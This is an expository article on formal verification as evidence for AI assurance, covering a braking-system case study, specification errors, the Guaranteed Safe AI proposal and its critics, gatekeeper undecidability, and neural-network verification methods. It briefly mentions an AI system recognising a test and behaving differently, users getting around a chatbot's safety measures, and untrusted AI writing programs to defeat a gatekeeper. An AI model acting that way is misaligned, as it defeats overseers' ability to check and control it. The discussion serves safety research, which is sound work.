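# Formal Verification by Automated Proof as Evidence for AI System Assurance

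## What assurance means, and what proofs and tests each contribute

Assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers seek it before anyone relies on an aircraft, a railway signal or a medical device. It is harder to obtain for AI systems because developers train parts of them on examples instead of programming them, and nobody can tell by inspecting the trained parts how they will behave in a new situation. Most of the evidence about such systems comes from empirical testing, which means running the system on chosen or sampled cases and drawing conclusions from the results. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a precise requirement in every case the model covers. It generally relies on automated proof, in which a computer program finds or at least checks the proof.

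Formal verification used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. That is changing because language models have become good at writing proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked on formal methods for twelve years before turning mainly to testing, dates the sharp improvement to the models of late 2025. Conventional programs can check these proofs and reject faulty ones, so nobody has to trust the model. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more how much confidence a proof should give, and about what.

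### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, a system can be assured only with respect to a particular claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property and gives the conditions, period and degree of uncertainty that apply. "The car brakes safely" does not qualify because it specifies none of these.

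*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a hypothetical carmaker whose automatic emergency braking system must satisfy a regulator. The carmaker must show, with confidence z, that in at least y% of cases the car always stays at least x metres from the car in front.

A radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance to the car ahead. A fixed rule takes the median of the three estimates, so that a single bad reading does little harm. A brake controller orders full braking when the median falls below a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed, and an actuator then applies the brakes. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only when the car in front has a certain minimum width, the laser's manufacturer does so only in air free of rain and snow, and nobody guarantees anything about the camera.

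In the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE define evidence as the data an argument refers to, such as tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument explains why the data supports the claim. An assurance case presents the claim, argument and evidence in a form that an outsider can audit, and engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE require the argument to be valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. They also require the premises to be true, so a valid argument based on a false assumption about the laser would not meet the standard.

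The argument that connects test data to claims is easy to neglect. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified this reasoning as the weak point for AI agents. Testers collect data from one system, under particular conditions and at sampled points. Ten thousand stops on a dry test track support a claim about motorway driving in sleet only if somebody can explain why the results should carry over.

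ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish two kinds of confidence. The first is that the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do, meets real-world needs, and checking this is called validation. The second is that the system as built and operated meets the specification, and checking this is called verification. A formal proof belongs almost entirely to verification. *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a browser interface for proof tools, explains that an accepted proof establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement captures the intended requirement.

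### DARPA's narrower definition

The US defence research agency DARPA uses "assurance" more narrowly in CLARA, a programme it opened in February 2026 to fund AI that combines learned and rule-based components. The programme's solicitation, as quoted by a questioner in DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks of logic.

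Grosof (2026), the programme's manager, explained verifiability and explainability to prospective applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. Verifiability means that software automatically checks the system's outputs by proving them correct. Explainability means that people can follow the proof and edit the knowledge behind it. Ideally those people include domain experts, such as compliance officers, who are not experts in logic or machine learning.

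A proof of this sort concerns a single output. It might show that an order to brake follows from the braking rule and a distance estimate of nine metres. A claim in the standard's sense can concern the system's behaviour over a range of conditions. Even many proofs for individual outputs would not establish such a claim without further reason to believe that the distance estimates are accurate.

The two definitions also accept different evidence. Under the standard, a long record of test drives can support a claim about the camera even though nobody understands how the camera works inside. Under DARPA's definition, the same record provides no assurance by itself. Grosof lists weak assurance among the disadvantages of machine learning, and DARPA's programme web page, *CLARA*, applies the same label to the common practice of tacking a reasoning component onto a language model. A machine-checked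 proof thousands of lines long, which no braking engineer could follow, could be excellent evidence under the standard but would meet only half of DARPA's definition.

In practice, DARPA also relies on measurement. Grosof's assurance measures include an error rate no higher than that of the best existing system and better reliability on whole tasks, including unusual cases. Teams can establish these only by running the system. One questioner objected that proofs about probabilities guarantee something only when the learned component's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match real frequencies. DARPA replied that it wants inferences to come with information about their own probabilities, such as interval bounds. Teams would also need data to check whether those bounds are right.

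Another questioner asked whether proofs and vetted building blocks would be enough to show explainability, or whether teams should plan for the ethics review that studies on people require. DARPA answered that it did not expect teams other than its independent evaluators to need such a review. That answer does not settle whether a proof counts as explainable before anyone has tested it on a reader. The standard's definition is more workable for a system with learned parts, and DARPA's conditions describe one especially demanding kind of evidence within that definition.

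### How formal verification works

Formal verification needs a mathematical specification, a model of the system (usually with a model of its surroundings), and a program that checks the model against the specification. The program either proves that the model meets the specification in every case or returns a counterexample, which is a concrete case in which the model fails. The program is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class and finds a counterexample to every false one.

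Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains a proof about a program that is short enough to follow in full. The program has two steps and works on two numbers, r and d. It halves d. Then, if the new d is no larger than r, it subtracts the new d from r. The specification is that if 0 ≤ r < d holds before the program runs, it also holds afterwards.

After the program halves d, r is at least 0 and less than twice the new d. If r is less than the new d, the program leaves r unchanged and the condition holds. If r is at least the new d, the program subtracts d from r, and the new r is at least 0 and less than d. These are the only two cases, so the condition holds for every starting pair, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

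Real systems have far too many cases for pencil and paper, and engineers turn to several families of tools:

- **SAT solvers** take a formula made of true-or-false variables and search for values that make the whole formula true. To verify a circuit, an engineer writes a formula that means "the circuit breaks its specification". If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the formula, no input can make the modelled circuit fail.
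- **SMT solvers** do the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arithmetic and data structures. An engineer could ask one for a true distance and three sensor readings such that the radar and the laser are both within half a metre of the truth and the median is not. The solver would report that there are none. These tools can be brittle, and Donaldson describes program proofs that fail or time out after someone merely renames an identifier.
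- **Model checkers** work on a model that moves from state to state, such as a controller that switches between cruising and braking, and examine every state the model can reach. If one of them violates the specification, the tool returns the steps that led there. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, which limits the size of system that the method can handle.
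- **Proof assistants**, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, let a user write out an argument of any intricacy. A small program at the core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Since acceptance depends on the kernel, it does not matter whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

Writing proofs with a proof assistant can take an enormous amount of work. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C code, and Donaldson cites a figure of around 165,000 lines for its proofs. Language models have already cut the work in small cases. Vin and colleagues wrote their Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, they used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which produced the proofs in a few minutes.

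### What a test covers and what a proof leaves out

Dijkstra's case against relying on tests began with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

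*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out an exception: if a program has a finite number of possible inputs, trying them all proves it correct. Faster machines have made this practical in more cases. At a billion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's circuit this way would take about seven months. Testing every possible camera image is still infeasible. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

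Testing, however, can examine the real system, including flaws that nobody thought to write down. After years of struggling to make proofs scale, Donaldson moved to fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs, and found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code, which developers then fixed. Tests still need a specification, because the tester has to know which results count as failures.

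A proof covers every case in its model, but not what the model omits. For example, the proof of Dijkstra's two-step program assumes exact halving. On a machine that rounds halves down to whole numbers, starting with d = 5 and r = 4 gives d = 2 and r = 2, so r is no longer less than d. The proof is correct, but the machine doesn't meet its assumption. Dijkstra knew about this problem and advised programmers to state at the outset which properties of the machine's arithmetic a proof relies on.

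Donald Knuth, another founder of the field, once warned users about some code of his that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". The short essay *complementary validation* (2008) repeats the warning, adds that people write proofs and can get them wrong, and recommends considering how likely an error is instead of whether one is possible. This suits assurance well because a proof and a set of tests can then count towards the same judgement.

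More things can be wrong with a proof about an AI system than with a proof about arithmetic. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for it to hold of the real system, including the proof tools and the hardware. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence alongside others, such as structured expert judgement, and judges its quality partly by how closely the verified model matches the implemented system.

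No proof checker can do all of this work. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a method in which a language model states the assumptions behind an algorithm and Lean checks each proof against the problem statement. A person must still confirm that the statement means what practitioners in the field mean. Some questions also cannot be stated mathematically. A proof can show that one way of managing memory uses less memory than another, but the quality of a language model's answers can only be assessed by measurement, because it depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

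### The braking system, part by part

A proof could establish much more about some parts of the braking system than about others. The last column of the table gives the evidence that Vin and colleagues used in their case study.

| Part | What a proof could establish | What needs tests or measurements | Evidence in the case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and laser sensor | What follows if the devices are as accurate as their makers state | Whether the devices are that accurate on the road | Assumed from the makers' guarantees |
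| Learned camera system | Limited properties of the network, for example that tiny changes to an image barely move the estimate | Whether the estimate is close to the true distance | Simulation, as part of the whole system |
| Median rule | That the median is accurate whenever two of the three estimates are | Whether the installed code and chip behave like the model | Proof in Lean |
| Brake controller | That it orders full braking whenever the estimated distance is below the threshold | Whether the installed code and chip behave like the model | Proof in Lean |
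| Actuator | How much the car slows if the brakes deliver a stated force | What the brakes deliver on real roads | Assumed to slow the car as specified with at least 99% probability |

The median rule can protect the car from camera errors even when nobody can prove much about the camera. If the radar and the laser both read within half a metre of the true distance, the median of the three estimates is also within half a metre, whatever the camera reports. If the camera's estimate falls between the other two, it is the median, and it must also be within half a metre of the true distance. If it falls outside them, the median is the radar's or the laser's estimate.

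This protection holds only when the makers' guarantees apply. The radar may read too high behind a motorcycle, and if the camera also reads too high, the median will be too high and the car may brake late. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes in the case study. Vin and colleagues covered those scenes by proof and used their eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. This showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a minimum of 91.55% at the same confidence.

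The higher figure depends on the makers' guarantees and on the assumption about the brakes, and Vin and colleagues add that their test results apply only to the simulated system. The simulated camera added a little random noise to the true distance. The case study used no trained network, so it provides no evidence about the hardest part of such a system to assure, a network that turns real images into distances.

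## Turning a safety requirement into a property that can be proved

Solvers and proof assistants cannot work with a requirement like "do not hit the car in front" until engineers turn it into a specification. To do this, engineers have to decide what could go wrong, which part of the system should prevent it, and under what conditions. Checking the proof does not establish whether those decisions were good.

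### From a hazard to a formula

Engineers start by identifying a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the emergency braking system, the hazard is that the car gets too close to the one in front to stop in time. They then make a component responsible for preventing this. Here it is the brake controller, which must command full braking early enough to avoid the hazard.

What counts as early enough depends on the operating conditions. Suppose the engineers consider only speeds up to 30 metres per second, a stationary car in front, and a dry road on which full braking takes at least 8 metres per second off the car's speed every second. (Moving traffic would need a further assumption about how hard the car in front can brake.) Suppose also that the distance estimate is never more than half a metre too high, that 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, and that the car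 should stop with 2 metres to spare. At a speed of v, the car covers 0.2v metres before the brakes take hold and at most v²/16 metres while it slows down. The danger threshold is therefore

T(v) = 2 + 0.5 + 0.2v + v²/16

At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, this comes to 31.5 metres. If e is the estimated distance, the controller's duty becomes:

At every time t, if 0 ≤ v(t) ≤ 30 and e(t) < T(v(t)), then the controller orders full braking.

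The requirement for the whole system is that the true distance d satisfies d(t) ≥ 2 at every time t, provided that the car starts outside the threshold and nobody pulls in front of it.

The controller's formula contains only numbers that the computer stores, so a verification tool can check the code against it directly. The system's formula contains the true distance, which no computer has access to, so proving it requires a model of the road, the brakes and the sensors. That model includes every assumption in the last few paragraphs.

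### Requirements with no mathematical definition

"Recognises a pedestrian" is much harder to specify than a requirement about distances or speeds, which are already numbers. It needs a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. The definition would have to include a child in a costume and a man half hidden by a van, and exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Developers of learned systems instead supply labelled photographs, which give the right answer only for those photographs.

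Engineers can sometimes avoid defining "pedestrian" by specifying what the whole car must do. They can work backwards from a requirement such as "keep 2 metres from any object" to how much camera error the rest of the system can tolerate. They still need evidence that the camera's errors stay within that limit.

When engineers want to prove something about the network, they usually prove a substitute. The best known is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input close to a given one. Let x be an image, written as a list of colour values, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. The network is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if

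for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single colour value. If ε is two levels out of 256, each of the 1.8 million values in a camera image can take up to five levels. The number of images covered by one proof can then have more than a million digits.

However, the formula does not mention pedestrians. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post in x, a proof of local robustness shows that it makes the same mistake in all the neighbouring images. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to everything is robust. Any network that gives more than one answer, as a useful one must, fails to be robust at some image, because a series of changes no larger than ε leads from any image to any other, and the answer has to change at some step.

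Engineers therefore prove robustness at selected images, typically from a test set, and each proof covers only the images within ε of the selected one. When ε is small, the proofs leave out most images a car will encounter, because many colour values change by far more than two levels when a pedestrian takes one step or the sun comes out.

### How a specification goes wrong

Even when a requirement is easy to write as a formula, the formula can fail to capture what the engineers intended. The controller's formula above, for example, is too weak. It specifies when the controller must brake but not when it must not, so a controller that always orders full braking satisfies it. The formula for the whole system has the same weakness, since a parked car satisfies it by keeping its distance from a stationary one. The engineers need another property, such as that the controller does not brake when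 the road ahead is clear.

A formula can also be true for trivial reasons. An "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose one engineer limits the speed to between 0 and 30, meaning metres per second, and another adds a minimum of 50, meaning km/h. No number satisfies both conditions, so a verification tool will prove the property for any controller, including one that never brakes. Logicians call such a property vacuously true. To catch this mistake, engineers run a vacuity check, which uses a solver to look for at least one situation that meets all the assumptions. They can also replace part of the formula with something absurd, such as "then 0 = 1", and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the part they replaced had no effect on the result.

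A false assumption about the environment is harder to notice. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 72 km/h would then need 50 metres to stop after the brakes took hold, but it would have only about 27. It would hit the car in front at nearly 50 km/h, even though the controller had met its specification and the proof contained no error.

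Engineers can test a specification by running the verifier on systems they have deliberately broken, for example by reversing the comparison with the threshold, halving the braking force or adding a second's delay. The verifier should reject every broken version. If it accepts one, the specification is too weak or vacuous. This test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. It would not expose the assumption about dry roads, because the verifier would check the broken systems against the same model of the road.

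Somebody who knows about brakes and roads has to review the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers this a good division of labour, since a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, however long the proof is. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The essay's main example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state. A braking specification is harder to review, because most of its possible errors are in the assumptions about the world, which are much longer than the formula. A later section discusses whether brake experts can read such formulas, which is also uncertain.

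### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A brake controller has one narrow job, but some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that are far more capable and do many different things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the best-known proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI. The position paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

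The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system or a particular output meets the specification according to the world model, or it calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the braking example, the world model contains the equations for stopping distance and the safety specification is the 2-metre rule. People mostly care about outcomes, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs.

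They consider testing inadequate for the most capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying model for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. But bridge builders work with approximate theories and generous safety margins, so this history supports careful modelling more than it supports proof.

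Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale that runs from having none to a complete encoding of everything that humans might want. Hand-written formulas for limited properties, like the braking rule, come a little below the middle. One level up are specifications written in logic in which a neural network supplies the meaning of concepts that nobody can define. "Brake for every pedestrian" would then be a usable formula, but somebody would still have to show that the network correctly identifies pedestrians. They acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's setting becomes more open. For instance, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it.

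Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They start from the facts that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write proof-carrying code, which is a program accompanied by a proof that it meets its specification. A simple checker would examine the proof, and secure hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid one.

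Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into a short Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector would be easier to read than the network, but there would still be no exact definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

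Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" until later.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has yet proved how an engineered system will behave in the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a formal tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of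 the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Many of the threats that worry AI researchers are harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a proof about a synthesis machine, a buyer could not easily tell whether the machine they received matched the one in the proof.

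In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, argued that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time examining the threats directly.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, mainly argues that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee, as long as it errs on the safe side. The braking model, for example, does not have to predict the grip of every road, only give a minimum that every road within the operating conditions provides. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus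 cannot infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body to show this. Ammann accepts that this rule would block some useful gene therapies. It would also let through a virus that destroys crops, so "cannot infect people" is a much narrower property than "harmless".

The proposal also allows for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of an error is at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The guarantee weakens quickly, and the proof does not establish the value of p. Ammann therefore favours guarantees over short periods, with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge.

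Omohundro commented under Ammann's reply that he had never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to be incapable of making anything else. That specification is far easier to write. But the original paper had described AI that would refuse to produce biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so the critics had good reason to read the proposal as they did.

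The two sides disagree less about where proof can work than their titles suggest. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, but recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replied, again in the comments, that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. This objection is the hardest to answer. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless, which is less convincing because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor is meant to detect when they fail.

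### What ARIA now funds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been putting these ideas into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

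Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan in May 2026. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA therefore took £18 million that it had set aside for training AI models and put it into tools for modelling and proof. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and runs until the end of 2027.

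ARIA is funding mathematical languages that can describe systems with physical, random and learned parts, and software that lets many AI agents work on large proofs at once. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and the assumptions around them will increasingly be what people have to take on trust. The programme is therefore looking for ways to help people write specifications and to show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

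The first applications are in cybersecurity, possibly followed by others in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. This starts the programme where its critics have the fewest objections, though Ammann does not present it as a concession to them. Dickson supports using proofs to find flaws in critical software, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

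### Why no procedure can certify every safe program

Mathematics limits what a verifier can do, even when everyone agrees on the specification and it doesn't involve the physical world. Suppose a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) calls "opening the safe". No procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

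Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, rules this out. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Given any harmless program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then opens the safe. The new program is harmless exactly when A never stops. A procedure that could identify every harmless program would therefore also solve Turing's problem.

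Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with an easier task. It may take as long as it likes and need not always reach a verdict, but it must back every approval with evidence that a machine can check, such as a proof. This gatekeeper can catch every unsafe program by running it until it violates the requirement, but no set of rules, however long, would let it approve every safe program. Requirements that a program keep a secret or eventually answer every request are harder still, because no set of rules can identify every violation of them either.

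One example is a program of a few lines that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper appeared. A second program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper's own rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the program searches forever and is safe. This argument is itself a proof that the program is safe, provided that the rulebook is sound. A larger rulebook could include that proof, but someone could then write a similar program that searches for evidence of the larger rulebook's approval.

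A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the permitted time and watch. Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper that is always right can do much better in the worst case. Such cases are rare among ordinary programs. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, running each for just 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status was known. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, which matters if the author is an untrusted AI system.

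A gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. Linux already does this with small extensions to its kernel, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe. Proof-carrying code works similarly, but whoever submits the program must find the proof. If the gatekeeper rejects a harmless program, the author can rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe.

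None of these results rules out proving that a particular program is safe, especially one designed with a proof in mind. An engineer can show that a controller never breaks a rule by showing that no single cycle of its program breaks it. In Dijkstra's two-step program, for example, each run preserves the condition, so the condition holds however many times the program runs. An image-recognition network usually performs a fixed number of operations on each image, and the number of possible images is finite, so undecidability is not an obstacle. The practical difficulties are the large number of possible images and the size of the network.

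## Proving a property of a neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that a verifier can analyze like any other program. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. Verification research has concentrated on one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is called active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

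Weighted sums are easy to deal with, since solvers can handle very large systems of linear equations and inequalities. The ReLUs make verification hard. Each can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and the output can follow a different linear formula in each.

The main methods can all be followed on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

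y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At most one of the two terms is positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. A verifier must derive this bound mechanically from the weights alone.

### Encoding the network for a solver

As with a circuit, the solver looks for a violation, which here is an input that gives y > 1.5. Let z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ be the values before the ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ the values after them, so that y = a₁ + a₂. These equations and the limits on the inputs are linear. For an SMT solver, the engineer adds a statement for each ReLU that either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0.

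A mixed-integer solver works with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU it needs a switch δ, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on z. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the constraints require a ≥ z and a ≤ z, so a = z. When δ = 0, they require a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so a = 0.

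A solver that exhaustively searches either encoding is sound and complete, as long as rounding errors do not affect the result. But the search can take far too long, so verifiers also use faster methods that only compute bounds on the network's output.

### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of the inputs with negative weights. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1, and x₂ − x₁ has the same limits. After the ReLUs, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so y is between 0 and 2.

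This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The calculation does not account for both nodes depending on the same inputs, so it adds two maximums that never occur together. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation preserves some of the dependence by enclosing the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines. Between z = l and z = u, the graph never rises above the line that joins its end points:

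a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The mixed-integer encoding gives the same line if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so a₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property and is the best possible bound.

The relaxation cannot prove some true claims, such as that y never exceeds x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 0, the network's real output is 0, but the lines allow each ReLU to be as high as ½, and therefore y to be as high as 1.

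Interval bounds and linear relaxations are both sound, because the ranges they give include every value the network can produce. Neither is complete. If the bound is too loose, the answer is "unknown", and the property could be either true or false.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound deals with loose bounds by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier picks a ReLU that could be in either state and recalculates the bounds separately for each state. If the bounds prove the property in one case, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the case again on another ReLU.

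In the example, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough to prove that y is at most 1.5, even with interval bounds. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is zero and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the same argument applies with the inputs exchanged. The two cases cover every input, so y is always at most 1. The same split proves that y never exceeds x₁ + x₂, because y − (x₁ + x₂) is −2x₂ in the first case and −2x₁ in the second, and neither can be positive.

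Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and a solver can settle it exactly. Networks with smooth activation functions never become exactly linear, so tools split ranges of values instead, and may never return a verdict if the output reaches the limit without crossing it.

### A claim that is almost true

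Now suppose the engineer claims that y is at most 0.999. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, and a linear solver finds a maximum of y = 1 at (1, 0). Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once on that input.

Random testing would probably miss the violations, which fill two small triangles at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the square of possible inputs. Each triangle has two sides of length 0.001, so together they take up one millionth of the square. A thousand random tests have a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of finding a violation. An even chance would require nearly 700,000 tests.

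Random inputs are a weak test, however. A tester who tries the corners will find the violation immediately, and so will an adversarial attack, which repeatedly adjusts the inputs to increase y. Many verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack fails, a violation may still exist, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum of y rather than the global one.

### Why the exact problem is hard

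Branch and bound can take exponential time, and there is good reason to doubt that any method avoids this for every network. Deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given range of outputs is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a yes answer can be checked quickly given a suitable hint. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, or proved that none exists.

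Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave an early proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate that a violation exists, but they did not rule out inputs with too many digits to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, which makes the remaining problem linear and therefore solvable in polynomial time.

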